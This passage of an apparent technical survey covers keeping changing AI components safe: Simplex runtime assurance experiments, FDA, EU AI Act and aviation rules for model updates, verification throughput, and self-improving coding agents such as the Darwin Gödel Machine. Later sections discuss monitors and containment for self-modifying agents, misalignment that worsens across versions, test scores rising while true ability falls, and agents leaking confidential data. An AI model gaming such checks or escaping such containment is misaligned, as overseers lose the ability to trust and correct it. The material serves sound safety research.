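The weights therefore change while the system is in use, which would invalidate any proof about the network itself. The Simplex proof still holds.

Phan and colleagues tried this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. In 10,000 runs, the baseline took over 456 times, and the system made about 71,000 updates to the network while the baseline was in charge. They then tested successive versions of the network without any protection, from the same 1,000 starting points:

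| Updates | Proposed an unrecoverable command | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Continuing the original training for another three million steps helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because the updates concentrated on situations the rover actually met. The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so the test doesn't show how well the improvement carries over to new surroundings. The final network failed 8 times in 1,000, so the rover still needs the decision module.

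Phan and colleagues' second test was an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and the baseline prevents this by turning the pump off. A pump can't take insulin back, so the module has to switch to the baseline before the excess dose. They started with a deliberately undertrained network. The baseline took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. On its own, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, and the retrained network never did.

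This example also shows how narrow a Simplex guarantee can be. The safe range for blood sugar has an upper and a lower limit, but the recoverable set covers only the lower one. The guarantee would still hold if a controller kept triggering the switch and so left the patient without insulin.

In 100 runs on the microgrid, the neural controller brought the voltage to its target in 84 milliseconds on average, compared with 116 for the baseline, and the module never intervened. Damare and colleagues then searched 100,000 starting states for small changes that would make the neural controller fail, and found five. Simplex prevented the violations that all five caused without it. When the baseline kept control long enough for 70 or more retraining steps in total, the retrained controller handled all five safely on its own. With only 40 steps, it still failed on some. These same five states had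 triggered the retraining, so the result doesn't rule out failures from other states.

How training treats rejected commands strongly affects whether the network stops proposing them. In a separate experiment with an inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues replaced each unrecoverable command with the baseline's command and trained the network only on the replacement. These networks proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalised for their own unrecoverable commands never did. If a developer trains a component behind a safety mechanism and doesn't penalise it for triggering that mechanism, the component may never learn to operate safely without it.

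### Replacing the proved baseline with runtime checks

All these designs need a baseline that somebody has proved safe, and for many machines nobody knows how to build one. A car can stop, but an aeroplane can't. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking the baseline's plans while the system runs. Each step works as follows:

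1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline adds a sequence of further commands that should bring the machine to safety afterwards.
3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If it is permanently safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command, which is the advanced controller's.
4. If the sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the last sequence it stored.

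"Permanently safe" means the machine stays safe during the sequence and for as long as it repeats the last command afterwards. For example, a sequence for robots moving in a plane can end with all of them coasting along paths that never cross.

The system always has a safe plan stored, because the decision module replaces the stored plan only with one that has passed the check. Safety then requires a permanently safe plan at the start, an accurate model of the machine, and a decision module that never accepts an unsafe plan. If the baseline controller produces bad plans, the module rejects more of the advanced controller's commands, but the machine stays safe. Developers can therefore update both controllers without a new proof.

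Mehmood and colleagues simulated up to 15 F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. The advanced controller flew each aircraft straight to the opposite side, which would have caused a collision in the middle. The baseline used the ACAS Xu networks, which were designed for encounters between two aircraft. Existing proofs about these networks cover single decisions and don't rule out a collision over a whole encounter. When the networks alone controlled three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,602 feet apart, and the required minimum was 1,500.

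Black-Box Simplex also interfered less. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept them 5,342 feet apart through large detours, while Black-Box Simplex let them come as close as 1,600 feet and fly much straighter paths. With all 15 aircraft, the smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet.

A margin of half a foot is enough only if real aircraft behave exactly as simulated. To allow for errors, the module would have to compute every state the aircraft might reach. That computation took about 2 milliseconds for seven simple robots, but Mehmood and colleagues consider it intractable for large nonlinear systems, and 15 F-16s have 240 state variables.

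Speed is also a problem. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft. If one processor simulates all 15, it can look ahead only about seven seconds in the two seconds between decisions, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. If a check runs out of time, the module stays safe by falling back on the stored plan, but the advanced controller loses control of the aircraft.

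### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied Simplex to a small neural network that balances a real pendulum. They ran the network on Linux in one virtual machine and the baseline and decision module in another. A hypervisor, the software that divides a computer into virtual machines, isolated the two so that a crash or cyberattack on the Linux side couldn't spread to the trusted side. The decision module also switches to the baseline if the network's output doesn't arrive on time.

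Checking whether a state was recoverable took less than 0.4 microseconds. Getting a command from the network took up to 3,976 microseconds, just under the 4,000 available.

Their system departs from the theory in two ways. The module checks the current state instead of predicting the next one, because computing time was limited and the estimated recoverable set was much smaller than the real one. They also tested that set by sampling its edge with the model's parameters varied by 5%, which they acknowledge can't give an absolute guarantee. The pendulum never got out of control in their experiments, but this is evidence from testing, and the Simplex proof doesn't strictly apply.

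In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tried to make switching less conservative. Their delivery robot must stay within one metre of a planned path. Whether the baseline can bring it back depends on how sharply the path bends and in which direction. A recoverable set valid for every bend is small, so they computed a separate set for each range of curvature in advance. As the robot drives, the module estimates the curvature of the path ahead and uses only the sets that apply. They also gave the robot more than one baseline, and the module allows a command if at least one baseline could recover from it.

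The robot stayed within its limit even when they injected faults, and the system also protected a controller trained to imitate recorded driving. A decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at worst 4.13 milliseconds, which is less than a tenth of the time between commands. Looking one step ahead was enough in a simulation that matched their model exactly. For a robot that didn't follow the model exactly, they used a more realistic simulator to measure, rather than prove, how far ahead the module had to look, and experiments on the real robot gave a similar answer.

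Jäger and colleagues considered safety filters as an alternative. A filter interferes less because it changes a dangerous command as little as possible instead of switching to another controller. But it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and on some machines the problem may take too long to solve or have no solution.

### Sensors and performance

The decision module depends on information about the machine's state. Phan and colleagues' rover has 32 distance sensors, and the proof assumes that no obstacle sticks out by more than a centimetre into the gap between two of them. If that assumption is false, the rover can hit something even if every trusted part works correctly.

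Cars and drones often use neural networks to detect obstacles. If the decision module relies on such a network, the guarantee again depends on a learned component, and updating the network can invalidate the guarantee. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) addresses this by applying the Simplex architecture to perception as well as control.

Simplex also doesn't ensure that the advanced controller performs well. After a bad update, the rover might brake, turn and start again every few metres without ever reaching its target. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller doesn't have to match what the advanced one can do, so losing the advanced controller can mean losing the function people bought the machine for. Developers still have to test each version's performance, for example with the statistical acceptance rules for self-modifying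 systems. Hobbs and colleagues regard runtime assurance as an addition to some confidence in the main controller, not a substitute for it.

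## What regulators require when an approved model changes

Regulators can ask for evidence about each new version of a model, or they can accept an unverified component if a trusted safeguard contains it. US rules for medical devices and the EU's AI Act take the first approach, and an American aircraft standard takes the second. None requires a formal proof about a neural network.

### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

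The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorise many medical devices before companies can sell them. The company normally has to apply again before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it improves its software through retraining, it could have to apply for every important update.

In December 2022, Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes in its application for the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan for an AI device into three parts:

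- **Description of modifications:** a short list of specific changes and the performance the maker expects from each.
- **Modification protocol:** how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

The current version of the FDA's guidance, from August 2025, recommends the same three parts. The guidance isn't binding, but a company must follow its plan once the plan is authorised. Departing from it can make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can then seize the device.

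A change needs no new application if the plan lists it and the maker followed the protocol. A significant change that fails either condition probably does need one. As Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, this is still the rule in the current version. The FDA's 2024 guidance illustrates it with invented devices, including these:

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new application |
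|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care alarm | Retraining reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within an agreed margin | The maker wants to advertise that the retrained model can also predict a crisis before it starts |
| Skin-lesion analysis for doctors | The software runs on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the listed specification | The software uses a thermal camera, or patients use it themselves |
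| Ventilator settings | Retraining improves the recommendations for one group of patients | The same retraining, but the maker had to judge the results by a different reference standard |
| Feeding-tube X-rays | Retraining raises sensitivity, and the software works with more X-ray machines | The software also looks for collapsed lungs |

The alarm's new ability might well help patients, but the plan included no method for testing it. In the ventilator example, the plan did list the change, but the maker still has to apply because it didn't follow the protocol.

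If a new version fails its tests and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker has to record the failure and keep the version off the market. The FDA also asks for tests against both the original device and the latest version, which guards against small losses adding up over successive updates. If the maker plans to reuse test data, the FDA asks how the maker will stop developers from learning too much about it. Dwork and colleagues demonstrated this problem with random labels.

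Most makers don't use these plans yet. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 machine-learning-enabled devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had one.

### An update made under a plan

Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update under that plan. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

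Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 combines the old network with a second one that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The plan required version 2 to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. Version 2 also had to be "non-inferior" to version 1, which meant showing that neither measure had fallen by 10 percentage points or more.

The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 detected 37 of these cases and version 1 detected 34. Among the 217 patients without the disease, version 2 correctly ruled it out in 191 and version 1 in 188. The 95% interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so version 2 passed comfortably. The interval includes zero, so the test doesn't show that version 2 is better.

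Using the same patients for both versions made the comparison much more precise. The interval for version 2's sensitivity alone is 21 points wide, but the interval for the difference is about half as wide because the versions gave the same answer for 290 of the 300 patients. Renggli and colleagues' method needs fewer labels for the same reason.

The test is still fairly weak evidence. A 10-point margin is wide when version 1 detects only 41% of cases, since a loss of that size would leave sensitivity at 31%. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also acknowledge that reusing the original study's patients isn't a new, independent validation.

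Version 1 remains in the product as a fallback for patients whose age, sex or lung capacity is missing. This resembles a Simplex design but lacks the monitor that would check version 2's answers and switch to version 1 when they look wrong.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Before selling such a system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against these requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that wasn't foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

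*Recital 128* on the European Commission's site, an explanatory note in the EU AI Act, lists a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. Under the same recital, changes to the algorithm and performance of a system that continues to learn after sale don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them in the first conformity assessment.

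Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. If the software's first assessment covered monthly retraining within stated limits, the company can do that retraining without a new assessment. But selling the same software to help employers decide whom to dismiss changes its intended purpose, so the exception doesn't apply.

The exception resembles the FDA's plans but leaves more open. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the provider has to document the planned changes, but that the Act doesn't specify in how much detail. "The model may improve through retraining" would presumably be too vague. *Article 96* requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the Commission's AI Office was still developing them in June.

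Providers have some time before this matters. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates for high-risk systems:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics. The original date was 2 August 2026.
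- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Until then, the rule on substantial modification has little practical effect, because the requirements used in the assessment don't apply yet. Systems on the market before these dates have a grace period, which generally lasts until their design changes significantly. This could encourage companies to keep an old model unchanged even when an update would make it safer.

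Medical devices in the EU must also comply with the Medical Device Regulation, under which an update may already require a new assessment. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cost and paperwork often lead makers to sell models that never change. In December 2025 the Commission proposed adding change control plans to this regulation too, but the proposal is not yet law.

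Freyer and colleagues welcome the plans but doubt the plans will help the most adaptable systems. A plan covers only changes the maker can anticipate when applying for approval, and a model that learns continuously from new patients may change in ways nobody anticipated. They add that how much freedom the plans give US makers depends on what the regulator will accept.

### Aviation: frozen models and guarded functions

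Commercial aviation requires far more reliability than a test on 300 patients could show. Hobbs and colleagues explain that aviation regulators treat a failure as "extremely improbable" only if its probability is about one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone, with the 99.9% confidence used earlier, would take about 6.9 billion failure-free hours. That is nearly 800,000 years of flying, which is far too long to repeat for every update.

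The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has started with models that finish learning before approval and stay frozen in service. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers these models but not ones that keep learning in flight. A developer can still retrain a model on the ground, but the retrained model counts as a change to an approved design and needs its own evidence.

As an alternative, ASTM International's standard F3269 describes how to use runtime assurance to bound the behaviour of an aircraft that contains a complex function, meaning one that engineers can't assure by the usual methods. As in Simplex, a trusted monitor, switch and recovery function surround the complex function.

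F3269 is a voluntary standard, so an aviation authority still has to accept its use for a particular aircraft. It shifts the strict reliability requirements to the monitor and the recovery function, because nothing else in the design prevents an accident if the monitor misses a dangerous state.

### The evidence each rule demands

| Rule | What the developer prepares in advance | Evidence about each new version |
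|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | List of changes, test protocol, pass marks, risk assessment | Performance tests under the protocol |
| EU AI Act exception for planned changes | Description and assessment of the changes | Whatever the first assessment set out; the Act doesn't fix the detail |
| EASA's 2024 concept paper | Evidence for one frozen model | New evidence for each version; learning in service is outside its scope |
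| ASTM F3269 | Evidence for the monitor, the switch and the recovery function | No proof that the complex function is safe; the developer still has to test how well it works |

In the FDA's guidance, "verification" means checking that a device meets its requirements, and the agency asks for this in the form of test data, acceptance criteria and statistics. The guidance never mentions formal proof, but it allows manufacturers to propose other approaches that satisfy the law, so a company could submit a proof as additional evidence.

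Proofs look most promising for automatic updates. The FDA is willing to consider plans in which software changes its own model without a person approving each update, and it suggests that makers set "guardrails" on how far such updates can go. A locally invariant domain is a guardrail with a proof. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that their certificates could serve as safety evidence for regulators. A provider could also use this evidence for the AI Act's exception, since certifying a region before sale both determines the permitted changes and assesses them.

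Such a certificate would cover only part of what the FDA asks for. It applies to new weights in an existing network, so it couldn't have covered Fibresolve's update, which added a second network. It also limits only the average error, and only on the kind of data the maker used to certify the region. The FDA wants tests on data that represent current patients, with separate results for high-risk groups. A model's average error can stay the same while its error for one of those groups rises. The maker could certify a separate limit for each group, but each added limit would further restrict what the model could learn.

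Statistical acceptance rules would fit into a plan more easily, because the FDA already asks for a statistical test of each change. A maker that expects frequent automatic updates could adopt Wu and colleagues' shrinking error allowances, which limit the chance of ever accepting a version that isn't an improvement. This might take a lot of data. Version 2 of Fibresolve passed a test for not being much worse, but with 300 patients it would have failed any rule that required proof of improvement.

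Runtime assurance could also support an application for some medical devices that have a safe action to fall back on, such as the artificial pancreas that Phan and colleagues simulated. A diagnosis has no such fallback. When Fibresolve reports that a patient doesn't have the disease, there is no simple way to check the result, and confirming it may require a surgical biopsy, which the software was meant to help patients avoid.

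## Whether re-certification can keep pace with self-improving AI

Fibresolve's makers had one new version to test, but the coding agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly rewrote its own program, producing 80 versions in about two weeks, or one every 4.2 hours on average. A guarantee can keep up with such a system only if each version can be checked very quickly or if the guarantee doesn't depend on the version.

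### What each approach promises and costs

| Approach | What it promises | What someone must specify | Cost of each new version | If the check fails or is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof for each version | The property holds for every input in the set | The property and the input set | A verifier run or a new proof, shortened by reuse | The new version waits |
| Comparison with the old version | The outputs stay the same or close | How far they may differ, and where | One comparison, cheapest for small changes | The developer verifies the new version directly or discards it |
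| Certified region | Every permitted weight setting meets the limit | The limit, and the data or inputs it covers | Moving weights back into the region | The network may not learn the new task |
| Statistical test | Failures are rare on inputs like the test inputs | How to judge an answer, and where inputs come from | New samples, often with labels | The new version waits |
| Simplex | The machine stays safe whatever the component does | Safe states, a model of the machine, a baseline | No proof, only performance tests | The baseline takes over |

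Verifying the component itself makes most sense where mistakes can't be detected at run time. If a network mislabels a scan, for example, the scanner keeps working normally, so a monitor detects nothing wrong. Verification can expose the fault before anyone uses the new version, and a version that passes can run without restrictions.

Simplex is most useful when versions change often. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying a runtime-assurance mechanism gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, because the proof covers only safety, not performance. Engineers can also try new control algorithms on real hardware without endangering it. A late check also matters less than a late proof, because it only makes the machine perform worse until the baseline hands back control, while a late proof can delay an update for days.

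### How fast checking has to be

Suppose the specification has p properties, and each takes v machine-hours to check from scratch. The developer has m machines, and reusing old work makes checking s times as fast. If the work divides evenly, checking keeps pace only if

pv/(ms) ≤ T,

where T is the average number of hours between versions.

In the 2026 contest, 658 checks on one CIFAR-10 classifier ran into the 1,000-second limit, and those checks alone take about 183 machine-hours. If a new version of this classifier arrived every 4.2 hours, the developer would need 44 machines to keep up, or 19 with IVAN's average speed-up of 2.4. With 20 machines and no reuse, each version would take about nine hours. After two weeks, the developer would have checked 37 versions and have 43 waiting.

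This example combines a classifier, a coding agent's schedule and a speed-up measured on other networks, so the machine counts aren't a forecast. They are probably too low, because they leave out the classifier's other 9,342 checks and because a check that timed out leaves no finished proof to reuse. The developer would also still have no answer for any of the 658 images. Ladner and colleagues include a warning from the benchmark's proposer that complete verification is becoming "a major computational bottleneck" for certified training.

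With a shorter time limit of 100 seconds, the same 658 checks take 18 hours and need only five machines, but some proofs that used to finish would time out.

Checking only the versions that somebody will use would help more. If all 80 versions are steps towards one final product, a single machine could run the 658 checks on that product in under eight days. This doesn't work for a coding agent that runs commands during its development, because each version is already in use when it writes the next.

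### Why a constant speed-up runs out

Suppose larger networks double the computation needed for each check every year, while the time between versions halves. The developer then needs four times as many machines each year. A constant 2.4-fold speed-up offsets the first seven and a half months of this growth, and a tenfold speed-up offsets the first 20 months.

These growth rates are hypothetical, and the time needed to check a larger network could rise much faster. In the worst case, each additional unstable neuron doubles the number of cases, so a 2.4-fold speed-up offsets only one more unstable neuron. IVAN's best result on a single instance, a 43-fold speed-up, offsets five. The speed-up also tends to shrink as updates get larger, so an AI system that improves a lot between versions would gain the least from reuse.

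Better verifiers could help more than reusing earlier verification results, because researchers can keep improving them. Checks on the ACAS Xu networks, for example, have become far faster. But those networks have stayed the same size, while developers elsewhere now build much larger ones.

Weaker guarantees meet the condition easily. Moving weights back into a certified region takes almost no time. Wu and colleagues' statistical check took far less time than training, although each further test gets a smaller share of the error budget.

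### Proof reuse that improves as the design grows

Reuse can give more than a constant speed-up when a system consists of parts with clear interfaces. *Learning to Formulate* (Ding and Shang, 2026) studies a design process in which a language-model agent proposes software and chip designs, and other programs optimise and check them. One example refines a matrix multiplication in five steps, from dividing up the sums to sharing memory banks. At each step, a solver checks that the more detailed design still does what the previous one did.

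The checker records which definitions and assumptions each proof relies on. After a change, it rechecks whatever changed and everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly, and keeps the remaining proofs. Ding and Shang prove that this method is sound if the record is complete and contains no circular dependencies, and if the checker accepts a proof only after accepting its premises. If a dependency is missing from the record, the checker could keep an out-of-date proof.

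| Steps in the design | Queries, checking everything | Queries, with reuse | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 23 | 15 | 1.51 |
| 3 | 43 | 20 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 65 | 22 | 2.41 |
| 5 | 92 | 27 | 2.51 |

The speed-up generally rises with the number of steps, because the checker handles only the new step while a full check also repeats all the old ones. If this trend continued, reuse could offset some of the work of building larger systems.

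The savings from incremental checking depend on each new step leaving the earlier ones unchanged. When an agent edited an existing program seven times, tracking dependencies saved less than 2% of the checking time, because the edits invalidated one large block of the proof. Reusing the results of identical solver queries inside that block raised the speed-up to a factor of 1.25. Over a history of 59 program versions, the speed-up was 1.15 times.

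Checking all 59 versions in that history took 83 seconds without reuse and 72 with it, little more than a second per version, so speed wasn't the main problem. The checker proved 45 versions correct for fixed input sizes and exact arithmetic. It left the other 14 unresolved, and faster checking would not have settled them.

Ding and Shang also give a single proof that covers every design a template permits, much as a certified region covers many weight settings. Checking one design from the template then takes about 25 milliseconds. The timing part of the proof covers only a small model with two groups of threads and five phases, so it doesn't extend to a full-size program.

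Neural networks benefit much less from tracking dependencies, because ordinary fine-tuning leaves few of the old bounds valid.

### AI-written proofs make re-certifying code cheaper

Writing a new proof from scratch may now be faster than carefully reusing an old one. Kan and colleagues' agent took a little over five minutes per lemma on Iris, where they say a single non-trivial lemma can take an expert hours or days. At that rate, re-proving all 4,257 lemmas every 4.2 hours would take about 90 agents working at once. If an update broke 1% of the lemmas, one agent could replace those proofs in under four hours.

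Verified software could therefore keep up with fairly rapid changes, provided that its theorems remain true and someone checks that they haven't been altered. Kan and colleagues' system automates part of this check by rejecting a file if the agent has dropped or changed a target lemma, or added an axiom that assumes what the agent was supposed to prove.

The agent started with statements that experts had already written. Nobody has written comparable statements for most of what people want from a general assistant, such as giving sensible advice. A language model can draft a specification, but a person still has to decide whether it describes the intended behavior, and the automatic checks tried with ProofPatch missed most wrong statements.

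People had already proved the Iris lemmas, so proofs of manageable length existed, but a true property of a large network may have no short proof. If every such property had one, then every 3-SAT formula without a solution would have a short proof that it has none, because these formulas can be encoded as networks. Most computer scientists doubt that such short proofs always exist. Some networks may have short proofs that branch and bound misses, and an AI system might find them, but nobody has yet produced one for a whole language model.

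### Self-modification that waits for a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an extreme form of re-certification, in which a Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own program, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

The program starts with one part that works on the machine's task, such as controlling a robot, and another that searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, the environment and the machine's utility, which is typically its expected total reward over the rest of its life. When the search finds a proof that a rewrite of the program gives higher utility than keeping the current one, the machine carries out the rewrite. The rewrite may also replace the proof searcher.

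The value of keeping the current program includes the value of any rewrite that program might find later. Suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 point per step, so never changing gives 1,000 points. Rewrite A takes 100 steps, during which the machine earns nothing, and then earns 1.2 points per step, for a total of 1,080. But if the machine keeps its current program, it would find rewrite B after 100 steps. B also takes 100 steps to make but then earns 2 points per step, so waiting for it gives 100 + 800 × 2 = 1,700 points. The machine therefore can't prove that A is better than keeping the current program. This is why Schmidhuber calls the changes the machine does make globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility function.

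Proving that a change is optimal establishes much more than that it is safe, so it needs a more demanding specification. Someone has to describe the environment in axioms and write a utility function that covers everything that matters. The machine must also ignore any improvement it can't prove, whether because the axioms are too weak or because it lacks the time or memory to find the proof.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study automatic gates, which are programs that always decide whether to accept an update. They prove that no such gate can, for every current program, accept all updates that are better and reject all others.

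The proof uses an update designed to make the gate's decision wrong. Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1, and the current program scores 0. The update runs the gate on its own code. If the gate accepts the update, the update outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a program that is no better. If the gate rejects the update, the update outputs 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement. Making the gate random or secret doesn't remove the problem. A gate that accepts only proved improvements never accepts a program that is no better, but it misses infinitely many real improvements.

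The theorem covers programs that can run any code for any length of time. It doesn't rule out a complete verifier for a ReLU network, where the obstacle is computing time. It also doesn't apply if the gate handles a limited number of updates and scores only what each one does within a fixed time, as real tests do.

When a test has a time limit, the test score can rise while the true score falls. Suppose a program solves six tasks correctly but too slowly for the test, so its test score is 0. Each update makes one of these tasks fast enough to count but stops the program from solving another. After three updates, the test score is 3, but the program solves only three tasks. The gate would have accepted all three updates. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

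### The Darwin Gödel Machine: tests instead of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues think that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved beneficial. For example, a tool for running tests seems likely to help a coding agent, but it may not, depending on how the underlying language model was trained. Their Darwin Gödel Machine therefore tests each change on programming tasks.

Each version combines a fixed language model with a program that controls how the model works. The first version could only run commands and edit files. In each round, an earlier version analyzes its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its program. Every version that can still edit code goes into an archive, and later rounds build mostly on versions that scored well and have few descendants.

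After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, while the initial version solved 20.0%. A separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements carried over to another model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the initial version solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best version solved 59.5%.

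In the SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the best version scored lower than their parents. A gate that accepted only higher scores would have discarded them, and the system would not have reached the best version by that route. The archive can keep weaker versions because nobody has to deploy them.

A bad update does more harm when a system always continues from its latest accepted version. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, accepting any update with a higher score led to an average worst drop of 5.0 points from an earlier peak. With their statistical rule, TRUST, the average was 0.05 points.

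Neither kind of test shows that a version is safe. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could worsen misalignment from one version to the next if the benchmark leaves out safety. They ran every version in a sandbox with strict time limits, recorded all changes, and found no sign of harmful behaviour. They relied on containment for protection, which is closer to runtime assurance than to re-certification.

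Later systems mostly search more efficiently. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates each version by how well its descendants perform. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's developers prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing this measure exactly would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system can only estimate it from tests. The same paper reports that the system scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a score of 56.7% for the same research group on a 60-task subset, and 78.3% for a newer system by Liu and colleagues. The systems used different language models, so the scores don't show which search method is best.

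In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also let the system rewrite the procedure that produces its improvements. Its score on Polyglot rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, about the same gain as the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Its score at predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper rose from 0 to 71%, but it started at 0 only because the first version gave its answers in the wrong format. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say the results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

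Some newer designs make the throughput condition harder to meet or even to apply. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-agent changes its own tools while working on a task, so there is no pause between versions for checking. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the check changes too. The reviewer that assesses work before the full benchmark runs evolves together with the coding agent, according to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026). The reviewer's early verdicts may therefore mean something different in each round.

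The checker can instead stay fixed while everything else changes. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own tools and methods for proving theorems. A problem counts as solved only if a trusted copy of Lean accepts the proof, whatever the agent reports. This works well for mathematics because Lean can check any finished proof, but few other tasks have such a reliable checker.

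### Guarding a version until its proof is ready

A developer can combine proof with runtime assurance. A new version can run under a strict monitor while a verifier examines it, and the developer can loosen the restrictions if the proof succeeds.

In the earlier example, a car travels at 20 m/s towards an obstacle, with a baseline that brakes at 5 m/s² and a decision module that checks once per second. If nothing is known about the new controller, the baseline has to take over when the car is 85 metres from the obstacle. If a verifier proves that the controller never accelerates within 85 metres of an obstacle, the baseline can wait until the car is 60 metres away, because the car covers at most 20 metres before the next check and needs 40 to stop.

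When the next version arrives, the threshold goes back to 85 metres until that version has its own proof. If the proof is late or fails, the car brakes earlier than necessary but stays safe.

The speed of checking still matters, because if each update immediately replaces the last and checking takes longer than the time between updates, no version ever gets the wider limits. The developer could instead keep the last proved version in use until the next proof is ready, which would delay the newest improvements.

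Re-certification can also improve the baseline. A Simplex system can operate only in states from which its baseline can recover, however capable the advanced controller becomes. If the new controller could steer safely around an obstacle at 30 metres but the baseline can only brake, the decision module will prevent the car from getting that close at 20 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues describe the upper limit on the states a system can use as the set of all states from which some controller could keep the machine safe. Getting closer to that limit requires a better baseline, so engineers could occasionally promote an advanced controller to that role. They would have to prove that it keeps the machine safe from every state in the larger set, which is harder than proving that it never accelerates near an obstacle, but they could do this once a year while the advanced controller changes every day.

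For self-modifying software, Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest exploring designs in which one part of the system can't be modified and can halt the rest. That part would resemble a decision module, but it would need a way to detect when it should act.

### Where there is nothing safe to fall back on

Hobbs and colleagues define safety through conditions on a machine's state, such as two aircraft staying at least 30 metres apart. A monitor can measure that distance and act before it becomes too small. No comparable measurement can tell us whether medical advice is misleading or whether code contains a hidden weakness.

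When a coding agent makes a bad change, the developer can fall back on the old code, but only if something first recognises that the change is bad. Using a monitor to judge whether each change is correct would require solving the same verification problem that Simplex was supposed to avoid. A narrower monitor can still help, for example by blocking access to the network or to certain files, but it guarantees only those restrictions.

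Some actions also can't be undone. After an agent has sent confidential data to a stranger, no baseline controller can retrieve it, so the monitor has to block the message before it is sent. Refusing to act is often a safe fallback for a language model, but not when someone needs urgent instructions. If people come to depend on an AI system for a task that no simpler system can do, switching it off may cause harm.
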